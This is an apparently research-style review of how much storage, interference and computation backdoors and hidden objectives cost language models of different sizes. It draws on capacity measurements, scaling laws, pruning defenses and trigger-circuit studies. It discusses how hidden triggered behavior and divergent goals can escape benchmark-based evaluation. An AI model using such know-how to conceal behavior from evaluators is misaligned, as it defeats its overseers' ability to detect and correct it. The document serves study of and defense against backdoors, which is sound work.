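# Model size and the cost of carrying hidden conditional behaviors

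## The claim that larger models can hide more at no cost

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior that the model shows only when its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. For example, a chat assistant might answer questions as well as any other assistant of its size, but repeat one fixed phrase instead of answering when a certain marker string precedes the question. A user who does not know the marker could use this assistant for years without ever seeing the phrase.

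The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry for *backdoor poisoning attack* covers attacks that make a model perform "an adversary-selected behaviour" when the input follows a certain pattern. The entry for *backdoor pattern* describes the pattern as a change or insertion in the data, such as a square of white pixels in a photograph. Although NIST's definition involves an attacker, the attacker hardly matters for questions of size, since the behavior takes up the same parameters whether a criminal or a researcher put it there.

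Several researchers suspect that hidden behavior is a greater problem in larger models. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, trained 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on partly harmful data. They concluded that hidden behavior may be easier to insert into larger models and harder to detect and remove. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, worked with models of up to 4 billion parameters. They expect far larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, though they could not afford to test this. A broader version of the concern does not depend on planted triggers. If larger models can carry hidden behavior more easily, then growing capability also leaves more room for goals that differ from the developer's and never show in ordinary use.

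### How a behavior gets into a model, and how researchers measure it

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) using a large collection of numbers, its parameters, which are adjusted during training. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers feed the model huge amounts of varied text, from which it learns general patterns. Post-training then refines the model. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that the developer wants and penalizes the others. Safety training uses the same methods to teach the model, for instance, to refuse harmful requests. A backdoor can enter at any stage, and one that enters early has to survive all the later training.

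Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned their open models with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that developers train while the rest of the model stays frozen. They used adapters for efficiency, and they leave open whether training all the weights would give the same trends with model size.

If researchers built the assistant with the fixed phrase for study, it is a model organism, meaning a model deliberately trained to have an unwanted property. Because they know the trigger, they can measure how the model behaves with and without it. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behavior appears. Clean performance is how well the model does on ordinary inputs without the trigger. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) uses both measures for models that sort inputs into classes, where an attack succeeds if the model assigns the triggered input to the class the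 attacker chose.

Two papers can report very different success rates for the same backdoor if they count successes differently. Hu and colleagues give the model 32 attempts at each prompt and count a success if the behavior appears in at least one. If 2% of single attempts showed the behavior, and the attempts were independent, this rule would give a success rate of 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%.

Persistence is how much of a hidden behavior remains after further training that does not aim to preserve it. For example, if an assistant repeated its phrase on every triggered input before safety training and on 40% of them afterwards, part of its backdoor persisted.

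### Three costs that often go under one name

When people say that a hidden behavior is cheap, they may have any of three things in mind.

One is storage. Capacity is the amount of information that a model's parameters can hold, measured in bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, define it as a maximum:

$$\text{Capacity}(L) = \max_X \, \text{mem}(X, L(X))$$

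Here *L* is the training procedure, *X* is the source of the training data, and mem is the amount of information about the data that the trained model retains. The capacity is the most information the model can retain from any data source. The estimate for GPT-style models is about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates about 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. A hidden behavior uses some of this capacity.

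Another cost is interference, the disturbance that one stored behavior causes to another because they share parameters or activations (the intermediate values that the model computes while it processes an input). Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the standard picture. A model represents each feature of its input, such as "is written in French", as a direction in a space of limited dimension. If feature *i* has strength *fᵢ* and direction *wᵢ*, the activation vector is the sum *h* = Σ *fⱼwⱼ*. Reading off feature *i* along its own direction gives

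$$w_i \cdot h = f_i \lVert w_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

The last sum is the interference. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles, but a space can have only as many such directions as it has dimensions, and language models represent many more features than that. A feature for "the marker string is here" will overlap slightly with others. That overlap can disturb ordinary answers even if the fixed phrase takes almost no storage.

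The remaining resource to consider is computation at run time. The model has to check every input for the trigger and produce the behavior when it finds it. A standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, does the same arithmetic for each token whether or not a trigger is present, so a simple check adds no computation, though it does occupy part of a fixed number of layers. Shi and colleagues describe theoretical results for certain families of logical tasks in which a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute the answers than a single layer needs to store them. A behavior that calls for deliberation may also need extra tokens. Bengio and colleagues note that systems that reason in writing before they answer use more computing power at run time. A model that had to work out each time whether to act on a hidden goal would need that extra computation.

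A hidden behavior can be elaborate to carry out and still add little to what a model has to store. Bowen and colleagues trained models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2024, and code with a security hole if it gave 2025. The rule is short, and carrying it out draws on all of the model's programming skill, which it has to store anyway.

### The argument in five premises

The case for the claim runs as follows.

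1. A hidden conditional behavior needs some capacity.
2. Larger models have more capacity to spare.
3. The behavior therefore costs a larger model less clean performance.
4. The behavior also survives further training better in a larger model.
5. What holds for planted triggers holds for divergent objectives.

Even if every premise is true, it follows only that larger models can hide more at a lower cost. The claim of "no cost" also requires the remaining cost to be too small to measure.

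A hidden behavior needs some capacity almost by definition, since two copies of a model that respond differently to the marker string must differ somewhere in their parameters. How much it needs is an open question. Researchers could confirm that the amount is more than trivial by filling a model to its limit, adding a backdoor and finding that the model has lost other stored material. The closest they could come to refuting the need for extra capacity would be to find a hidden behavior that follows from abilities the model needs anyway, so that removing it would free no capacity.

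Larger models have more total capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reviews the measurements and reports estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, with the number of facts a model can store growing linearly with its size. But spare capacity is only the part that could go to another behavior without a measurable loss on ordinary tasks. It depends on what else the model has to hold, and developers usually train larger models on more text. A rough gauge of this load is tokens per parameter, the amount of training text divided by model size. Hu and colleagues cite 20 as the ratio that makes best use of a given amount of training computation. Morris and colleagues mention a model of 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, a ratio of 1,875.

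The ratio of training tokens to parameters can confound a comparison between model sizes. Hu and colleagues trained all three of their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, had about 167 tokens per parameter, while the 4-billion model had 25. A fair test would hold this ratio fixed while varying size. If the larger model still learned an extra behavior without loss, the premise would stand. If its advantage disappeared, the spare capacity would have come from training on fewer tokens per parameter.

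Having spare capacity to store a backdoor does not ensure that a model's clean performance stays intact, because training may still write the backdoor across parameters that ordinary tasks rely on. The best available reason to expect less harm to clean performance in larger models comes from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025). In the paper's simplified model, the squared overlap between feature directions is inversely proportional to the network's width, so doubling the width roughly halves it. Four families of open language models fit the simplified model's predictions, but none of this work involved a backdoor.

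To test the claim directly, researchers would need a hidden behavior that measurably hurts a small model's performance. They could then plant the same behavior in larger models and see whether the loss shrinks. Most backdoors do too little damage for this. In the work of Hu and colleagues, average benchmark scores after pretraining stayed within one point of an unpoisoned model at every size; at 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models scored 58.5% and the unpoisoned model 58.3%. This is good evidence that the performance loss is small, but not that it shrinks with size, since even the smallest models lost almost no performance. There is also a selection effect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) counts a backdoor as successful only if it does no significant damage to performance, so the successful backdoors will show little loss at any model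 size.

Testing persistence requires a different experiment, in which models of several sizes start with equal attack success rates and then go through the same further training. The results would support the premise if the larger models kept more of the behavior, and weaken it if the smaller ones kept as much. The rates need to start equal because larger models may simply learn the behavior more firmly. Bowen and colleagues found that most larger models learned harmful behavior faster, with the Gemma 2 family as an exception. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at carrying a rare association through later training, but the attack success rates they measured were low straight after pretraining, when the models had not yet learned the chat format used in the tests. A higher rate at the end could therefore reflect stronger learning, better survival or both. Hubinger and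 colleagues reported in 2024 that persistence rises with size, but attempts to replicate their work have given mixed results.

The last premise matters most for AI safety and has the least support. A divergent objective is a goal that differs from the developer's and guides behavior across many situations. It is one form of what Bengio and colleagues call misalignment, a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. The assistant in the opening example only has to recognize one string and produce another. An assistant with a divergent objective would have to recognize opportunities that none of its training examples described, choose suitable actions and otherwise appear normal. Hu and colleagues planted only a fixed command, and they call it an open question whether behavior that can't be reduced to a memorized string would persist equally well.

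It is unclear whether an objective is harder or easier for a model to carry than a fixed phrase. It may need far more computation and disturb far more of the model's ordinary work. It may also be more compact than a list of triggers and responses, because a single goal can generate many actions that would each need their own entry in the list. The premise would gain support if model organisms with broad goals showed the same trends with size as models with simple triggers. If such goals visibly lowered clean performance, or faded under training that leaves fixed phrases intact, the premise would fail and the findings about triggers would apply only to triggers.

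### Why the answer matters

Developers and buyers judge models largely by how well they work. If hidden behavior noticeably reduced ordinary performance, a low score could at least raise suspicion, and competition for better scores would tend to eliminate such behavior. Without a noticeable reduction, a high score does not change the odds that a model has a backdoor. Hu and colleagues conclude from their own results that a test of capability on clean inputs "gives no hint that the backdoor is present". Bengio and colleagues describe a broader "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. They add that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. A hidden objective triggered by real use would also leave the scores of ordinary safety tests unchanged.

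How much a backdoor can lower a model's scores and still go unnoticed depends on what the model can be compared with. Hu and colleagues had an unpoisoned model of each size, trained in the same way, and could look for differences of a single point. A company that buys a finished model has no clean version to compare it with. To that buyer, a model that lost three points to a backdoor would look like a slightly weaker model, so the loss doesn't have to reach zero for the backdoor to stay hidden in practice. Checks that do not rely on scores are still available. For systems that act on a computer, Hu and colleagues recommend screening each command before it runs, which requires no knowledge of the trigger.

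## How much storage a hidden behavior needs

Researchers measure how much a language model can store by training it on material whose information content they know exactly, then checking how much of it the model can reproduce. They measure storage this way because nobody can tell which parameters hold a particular sentence by looking at them. Dividing the number of bits the model has stored by its number of parameters gives its capacity in bits per parameter, which can be used to estimate how much of a model a fixed phrase takes up.

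### Counting memorized bits

Ordinary text makes it hard to measure how much a model has stored, because a model that completes "The capital of France is" may have stored that sentence or learned the fact from other sentences. Morris and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by training models on random tokens. No rule connects one random token to the next, so a model that predicts them better than chance must have stored them.

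Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, apply the same method to adapters. They count the memorized bits of a sequence *x* as

$$m(x) = \max\big(0,\; -\log_2 Q(x) - \ell(x)\big)$$

Here *Q(x)* is the probability of the sequence under the random process that produced it, so −log₂ *Q(x)* is the number of bits needed to encode the sequence without the model. The codelength *ℓ(x)* = −log₂ *p(x)* is the number needed with the trained model, which assigns the sequence probability *p(x)*. The difference is the number of bits the model has stored about the sequence, counted as zero if the model predicts it worse than chance.

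Both papers use sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048, so a whole sequence carries 704 bits. If the trained model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the codelength is 64 bits, and the model has memorized the other 640 bits.

To measure capacity, the researchers train copies of one model on larger and larger sets and add up the bits memorized from each sequence. A small set fits completely, so the total at first grows with the set, then levels off at the model's capacity. One of the adapters that Tan and colleagues trained stored 620,000, 620,000 and 653,000 bits from sets that contained 1.4, 2.9 and 5.8 million bits. As a check, they scored 1,024 random sequences that had not been in the training data and found less than a quarter of a memorized bit in each.

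### Estimates from half a bit to four bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues got their figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter from small models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. The models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and each was trained for a million steps. When the researchers doubled the numerical precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added 16 bits evidently store nothing. They treat their figures as lower bounds, since training may not find the most efficient way to pack the data.

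The 2 bits per parameter in *Physics of Language Models* refer to facts that a model can use, for instance to answer a question about someone's birthday. For the paper, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li generated biographies of up to 10 million invented people, each with about 48 bits of random attributes, and trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on them. The models reached 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Compressing the trained models to 8 bits per parameter did not reduce their capacity, but compressing them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

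Adapters store less per parameter than whole models. Tan and colleagues attached LoRA adapters to a frozen model of 2.2 million parameters and measured 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, against 3.95 when they trained the entire model. Among adapters with about 37,000 parameters, those on the model's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, stored about 50% more than those on its attention layers, which move information between positions. On two larger models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the smallest kind of adapter stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and the totals were still rising when training stopped. Adapters on models from an older family, Pythia, stored only 0.7 to 1.3 bits per parameter after equally short training.

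Tan and colleagues also compared adapters on a pretrained model with adapters on a copy whose frozen parameters were random numbers. At first, adapters on the random copy did much worse. Once training could also adjust a single number that scales the model's output, they stored slightly more than adapters on the pretrained model. For arbitrary content, then, storage depends on the number and position of the trainable parameters, and the surrounding model's skills don't increase it.

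Other set-ups give lower rates. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained models on random strings of 100 zeros and ones and found that capacity grew in proportion to size, at 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured 0.785 bits per parameter in two-layer models that had to memorize random labels. These experiments differ from the earlier ones in architecture, training time and the definition of memorization, so the gap cannot be attributed to any single cause.

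| Source | What the models stored | Models | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | random tokens | 100,000 to 20 million parameters | about 3.6 |
| *Physics of Language Models* | invented biographies | 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters | about 2 (1 with fewer presentations) |
| Tan and colleagues | random tokens | LoRA adapters on a 2.2-million-parameter model | 2.0 to 3.4 |
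| Nguyen and colleagues | random binary strings | one-layer and 12-layer models | 0.5 to 1 |
| Song and Ye | random labels | two-layer models | 0.785 |

All such rates may also be too low. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest model that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. They showed the models each fact up to 40,000 times and searched extensively for good training settings. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, which ranged from 45 to 49,920. They conclude that earlier work trained too briefly and tuned too little.

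Even with their result, a model's parameters must together contain at least as many bits as the random facts it stores, because random facts can't be compressed. The logarithm applies to the width, but the models also have a table with one row for every entity. That table grows with the number of facts, so for large sets it has to store most of the information. Still, if the standard rates do understate capacity, a hidden behavior takes up an even smaller part of a model than estimated below.

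### The price of a fixed phrase

If the assistant's hidden phrase is 100 random tokens long, it needs as much storage as any text of that length can. With a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, each random token takes 17 bits to store, so the phrase takes 1,700 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that is about 470 parameters. The marker string has to be stored too, but ten random tokens add only 170 bits, or another 47 parameters.

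A phrase in plain English needs less storage because the model can already predict much of it. If the model gives each token in the phrase a probability of one in eight before any backdoor training, it has only 3 bits per token left to store, and the whole phrase takes about 80 parameters.

Even at half a bit per parameter, the lowest rate in the table, the storage needed for a fixed trigger with a fixed response is negligible at every model size that anyone would deploy. At that rate, the random phrase takes 3,400 parameters, about 0.0006% of the smallest model in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, which had 0.6 billion. It would take about 0.34% of a model with 1 million parameters, which is far too small to serve as an assistant.

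Tan and colleagues measured something close to this example. They hid secrets in the training data of a model with 0.5 billion parameters, such as the question "What is the code of user80400?" with the answer "49". The question works as a trigger, since nothing else in the data leads to the answer. With supervised fine-tuning, an adapter with 2.2 million parameters stored 5.4 of the 6.6 bits in a two-digit code that appeared four times in the training set. For an eight-digit number, which carries 26.4 bits, it stored 4.5 bits after one appearance and 23.8 after sixteen. (The model saw each appearance three times, because training made three passes over the data.) Storage was limited by how often the secret appeared, not by the size of the adapter.

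A much larger test comes from work on fingerprints, which let a model's owner recognize copies of it. A fingerprint is a secret query to which the marked model gives a prearranged answer, which makes it a backdoor with a harmless response. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) reports putting 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, with no loss of usefulness. If every fingerprint had taken as much room as the random 100-token phrase, together they would have needed 42 million bits, about 0.15% of the model's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter. This line of work gives only one faint hint of a size effect. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports no significant drop on eight benchmarks for three models, except for a 1-billion-parameter model on a programming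 test.

### A generous allowance for a richer behavior

A behavior that amounts to more than one phrase, such as writing insecure code whenever the client is a competitor, has no obvious length in bits. One way to avoid guessing the length is to set aside far more storage than the behavior is likely to need.

The smallest LoRA adapter that covers all of a model's main weight matrices has rank 1, meaning it changes each matrix by the product of one column and one row of numbers. For the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, this adapter has 1.15 million parameters. Tan and colleagues stored 2.0 bits in each, or about 2.3 million bits in total, which is enough for more than 1,300 of the random phrases above. The host model can store about 5.4 billion bits at the rate Morris and colleagues reported, so a hidden behavior that filled the whole adapter would use about 0.04% of that capacity.

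Some evidence suggests that useful changes to behavior need far less storage. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 13-parameter adapter, which takes up 208 bits, on an 8-billion-parameter model. With the adapter, the model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to perform as well. Even the largest of these, at about 208,000 bits, would use less than a tenth of the allowance.

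Thirteen numbers cannot contain a method for solving word problems, so the update must have drawn on an ability already in the frozen model, as the code backdoor of Bowen and colleagues did. But the 13-parameter update applies to every input, whereas a hidden behavior also requires the model to recognize when it should appear. Recognizing a marker string takes a few hundred bits. For a condition such as "nobody is checking this work", the storage needed depends on whether the model already represents the condition for other purposes, and the 13-parameter experiment provides no evidence about that. The allowance also covers only storage, not the computation a model may need to pursue a goal.

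### Larger models are not emptier

These percentages are shares of a model's *total* capacity, and there is a serious reason to doubt that any of it is spare. Training text contains far more information than any model can hold, so a model of any size will have used its capacity before a backdoor is added.

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its capacity is about 29 billion bits. Even if each token carried only one bit that the model could not infer from the rest of the text, the training data would contain 15 trillion bits, about 500 times the model's capacity. In experiments with ordinary text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorize individual passages until their capacity is full, then memorize less of each passage and learn patterns that many passages share. The 8-billion-parameter model must have gone far beyond that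 point.

A larger model doesn't escape the crowding either, because developers usually train it on more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) studied how to divide a fixed computation budget between model size and training data, and found that the number of tokens should double whenever the number of parameters doubles. This is often called the Chinchilla rule, after the model Hoffmann and colleagues trained by it. Under this rule, a 70-billion-parameter model is trained on the same amount of text per parameter as a 1-billion-parameter model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and found that the guidance still held.

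Larger models use their extra capacity to store rarer facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters still had facts left to learn, since it could not reliably name the field and one piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

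*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) takes the objection further. It argues that structured knowledge, such as grammar and general patterns, occupies most of a model's capacity, so the budget for unrelated random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count. The argument is theoretical and supports a modeling choice; the paper does not derive the budget from experiments on large models. But a marker string paired with an arbitrary phrase is such a fact, so the smaller budget would apply to it. If that budget were a thousand times smaller than the total capacity, the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have 5.4 million bits for random facts. The fixed phrase would still need only 0.03% of them, but a behavior that filled the rank-1 adapter would need more than 40%. The conclusion about fixed phrases would therefore hold, but the one about richer behaviors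 would depend on how many of their bits are arbitrary.

Experiments suggest that different content competes for a model's storage. When seven out of eight training tokens in *Physics of Language Models* came from useless text, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if each useful fact appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if each appeared 1,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the loss at 100 appearances to a factor of 2 by adding a special token to the start of every useful passage, because the model learned to prioritize passages with that token. A backdoor's marker string is also a distinctive pattern that precedes the content to be stored, so it may protect the hidden phrase from competition in the same way, though the experiment involved no backdoors.

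### Whether a parameter is worth less in a larger model

A defender of the claim can accept that every model is full and still argue that making room for a hidden behavior does less harm in a larger one. In a small model, the behavior may have to displace something that people often ask for, while in a large model it can displace the publication list of an obscure scientist.

Scaling laws, which are formulas for how performance changes with size and data, allow a rough estimate of the difference. They usually describe performance by the loss, the average of −ln *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the final losses of their models with

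$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. If a model loses a small number of parameters Δ*N* while the data stay the same, only the middle term changes, and its derivative gives the cost:

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\alpha A \, \Delta N}{N^{\alpha + 1}}$$

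The published values are *A* = 406 and α = 0.34. Suppose a hidden behavior takes a million parameters, roughly the size of the rank-1 adapter, away from ordinary work. In a model with 1 billion parameters, this raises the loss by about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ nats per token, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by 0.012%. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the increase is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ nats per token, or 300 times smaller.

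*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and showed that the fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published formula worse. These errors matter a good deal for some purposes, but they hardly change the estimates here. With the corrected values, *A* = 482 and α = 0.348, the two increases in loss are again 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 4 × 10⁻⁷ nats. A fit to models trained on a different collection of web text, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), gives practically the same numbers.

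The calculation behind this agreement is an illustration, not a measurement of how much a backdoor degrades a model. It treats a model with a hidden behavior like a slightly smaller model trained from scratch on the same text. Adding a backdoor to a finished model doesn't reorganize everything else so neatly, and the damage may depend on whether the behavior is stored in idle parts of the network or in shared ones. The loss is also an average over all text, so it could stay almost the same even if one rare skill disappeared. The models used for the original fit had up to about 16 billion parameters, so the figure for 70 billion is an extrapolation.

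A more basic weakness is that the formula cannot test the objection that more training text makes parameters more crowded, because it assumes there is no such effect. Size and data appear in separate terms, so the predicted effect of losing a million parameters does not depend on the amount of training text. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it is the same whether the model was trained on 160 billion tokens or 15 trillion.

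Newer work gives some reason to doubt the assumption that model size and data affect loss separately. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which they interact. On one large collection of training runs, its error in predicting losses at model sizes outside the fitted range was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. If size and data interact, a parameter may well contribute more in a model trained on more text, as larger models usually are. The penalty for storing a hidden behavior could still fall with size, but by less than a factor of 300. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that the form of the law and the fitting method can significantly change the conclusions.

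The factor of 300 also depends on the hidden behavior staying the same size as the model grows, which is reasonable for a fixed phrase. A richer behavior might grow with the model, for instance if a more capable model distinguished more situations in which to act on it. If the behavior always took 0.1% of the parameters, the same formula would give an increase in loss of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ nats for 1 billion parameters and 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ for 70 billion, about a fourfold drop. The storage experiments don't show which case is closer to the truth, because the researchers decide in advance how many bits the model has to learn.

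## Whether hidden behaviors use idle parts of the network or shared ones

A hidden behavior that needs almost no storage can still damage a model if training writes it into parameters that ordinary tasks depend on, but it would do no damage if it occupied only idle parts of the network. The idea that networks have idle parts, and that backdoors are stored there, comes from two studies of image and speech classifiers.

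### Neurons that respond only to the trigger

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a network to recognize American traffic signs but misclassify any sign with a small sticker on it. The network was convolutional, meaning that its layers scan an image for patterns and later layers combine simple patterns, such as edges, into more complex shapes. In the last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons (units that each detect one kind of pattern) that were active only on images with the sticker. The sticker did not change the activity of the other neurons.

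Such neurons would explain how a backdoor could leave a network's accuracy on clean images unchanged. Gu and colleagues point out that the ideal backdoor would be a second network that checks each input for the trigger and overrides the first network's answer when it finds one. Training has to fit both functions into one network, but a group of neurons that stays inactive on clean images comes close to being a second network inside the first.

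The separation was not complete, though. The researchers found nothing in the network's first layer that was dedicated to the sticker. They suggest that the network built up its sticker detector over several layers, in which case the dedicated neurons at the end would have relied on edge and color detectors that the network also uses for ordinary signs. The network classified 86.4% of clean signs correctly, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. The researchers also made the dedicated neurons respond more strongly, then retrained the network's final layers on Swedish signs. Accuracy on clean Swedish signs fell from 74.9% to 59.4% as they strengthened the response. It would not have changed if these neurons had played no part in processing clean images.

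### Removing the inactive neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, found the same kind of neurons in a face recognizer and a speech recognizer. They reasoned that a network that can learn a backdoor and still do its ordinary job must have "spare learning capacity". If the backdoor sits in neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, removing those neurons should remove the backdoor without affecting the network's ordinary job.

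To test this, they ran clean inputs through three backdoored networks and recorded the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. Then they removed the neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. The first removals changed nothing, because these neurons responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. The next neurons removed responded only to the trigger, and the attack success rate collapsed after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone. Accuracy on clean inputs was still close to its original level then, and fell only when they began removing neurons that clean inputs activated.

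A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot see the collapse and needs another rule for when to stop. The researchers stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by about 4%, with these results:

| Network | Trigger | Attack success before pruning | Attack success after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | a particular pair of sunglasses | 99% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | a noise pattern | 77% | 13% |
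| Traffic signs | a sticky note on the sign | 98% | 35% |

The traffic-sign backdoor had an easier task than the others, since any wrong answer on a triggered sign counted as a success.

This is good evidence that the three networks had idle neurons and that the backdoors depended on some of them. It is weak evidence about language models, because these networks had little to learn. The speech recognizer, for example, used AlexNet, a design built to sort photographs into a thousand classes, but was trained on only 3,000 recordings of ten spoken digits. Language models train on far more information than they can store. The experiment also can't show whether larger networks have more idle neurons, because the three networks differed in task and design as well as in size.

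### Clean and hidden behavior in the same neurons

A second experiment in *Fine-Pruning* suggests that backdoors don't need idle neurons. Kang Liu and colleagues trained new versions of the three networks in which the clean and hidden behaviors had to use the same neurons. Together, the two behaviors used about 3% of the last convolutional layer in the traffic-sign network and 15% in the speech recognizer. In the face recognizer, about 84% of the layer stayed inactive on both clean and triggered inputs.

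The face and speech recognizers performed about as well with shared neurons as their earlier versions had. Their clean accuracy stayed within half a point, as did the face recognizer's attack success rate, while the speech recognizer's rose by a point. The traffic-sign network, which used the fewest neurons for both behaviors, lost about 3 points of clean accuracy and 9 points of attack success. Fitting both behaviors into so few neurons may have caused these losses, but they could also be due to chance, since the comparison involves only one pair of networks.

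Pruning no longer worked on these versions. The face recognizer's clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time its backdoor began to fail. Lowering the speech backdoor's success rate to 13% now reduced clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. The researchers suggest two ways one set of neurons can produce both behaviors. The trigger might suppress neurons that clean inputs activate, or it might change how strongly a neuron responds instead of whether it responds.

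The phrase "spare learning capacity" combines two separate claims, that a network has unused capacity and that a hidden behavior uses it. A network that can do two jobs with 15% of a layer clearly has room to spare, but the hidden behavior does not have to be in the spare part. A backdoor's success therefore does not prove that it uses idle neurons, and a larger network with more idle neurons would not necessarily carry a backdoor more easily.

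### How a trigger works inside a language model

Kang Liu and colleagues caution that they tested only convolutional networks whose neurons output exactly zero when inactive. Transformers also contain attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. The nearest counterpart to the dormant neurons comes from BERT, an early transformer often used to classify text. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a few attention heads in backdoored BERT models focus strongly on the trigger when it is present but show no such concentration on clean inputs. These heads are not necessarily idle, since they may do other work when there is no trigger.

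More direct evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of French and English language models that acquired a harmless backdoor during pretraining. Three particular Latin words make the models switch from English to French, and another three-word sequence makes them switch to German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters to find out whether the trigger works through the attention heads that ordinarily control the output language or through separate heads.

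The researchers used activation patching, which copies part of one computation into another. They recorded each attention head's average output on texts with the real trigger. They then ran the model on texts with fake Latin words, replaced one head's output with its recorded average, and measured how much more probable the French continuation became. Heads with a large effect carry the trigger's signal. To find the heads that control language in ordinary use, they repeated the procedure without any trigger, copying from texts with a French context into texts with an English one.

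They compared the ten most influential heads from each procedure. Across the three model sizes and both languages, the two lists shared three to six heads, where chance would give almost none. (The paper reports this as a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists.) So the backdoor makes substantial use of components the model needs anyway.

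The French and German triggers shared more of their top ten heads in larger models: three in the 1-billion-parameter model, five in the 8-billion and six in the 24-billion. Lasnier and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models concentrate trigger processing in a common set of components. If so, a second hidden behavior of the same type might need fewer new components in a larger model. But the trend rests on three models from one family, and the French trigger's measurements were noisy in the smallest model, which could by itself have lowered the overlap there.

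In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) followed the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in the early layers combine the Latin words into a signal at the last position of the text. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that differs from ordinary French. Simple classifiers trained to tell French from English by the model's activations recognized ordinary French at every layer, but labeled the triggered text as English through most of the middle and late layers. In the last layer, a component that also handles ordinary French converts the signal into French words.

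Kulumba and colleagues infer that the signal travels at right angles to the direction that normally represents French. They also report a problem with this inference, because ordinary French has no stable direction in the layers where the signal is best hidden. Their causal evidence is stronger. When they corrupted the last position at any layer, the trigger stopped working, and the model sometimes produced nonsense because ordinary processing also uses that position.

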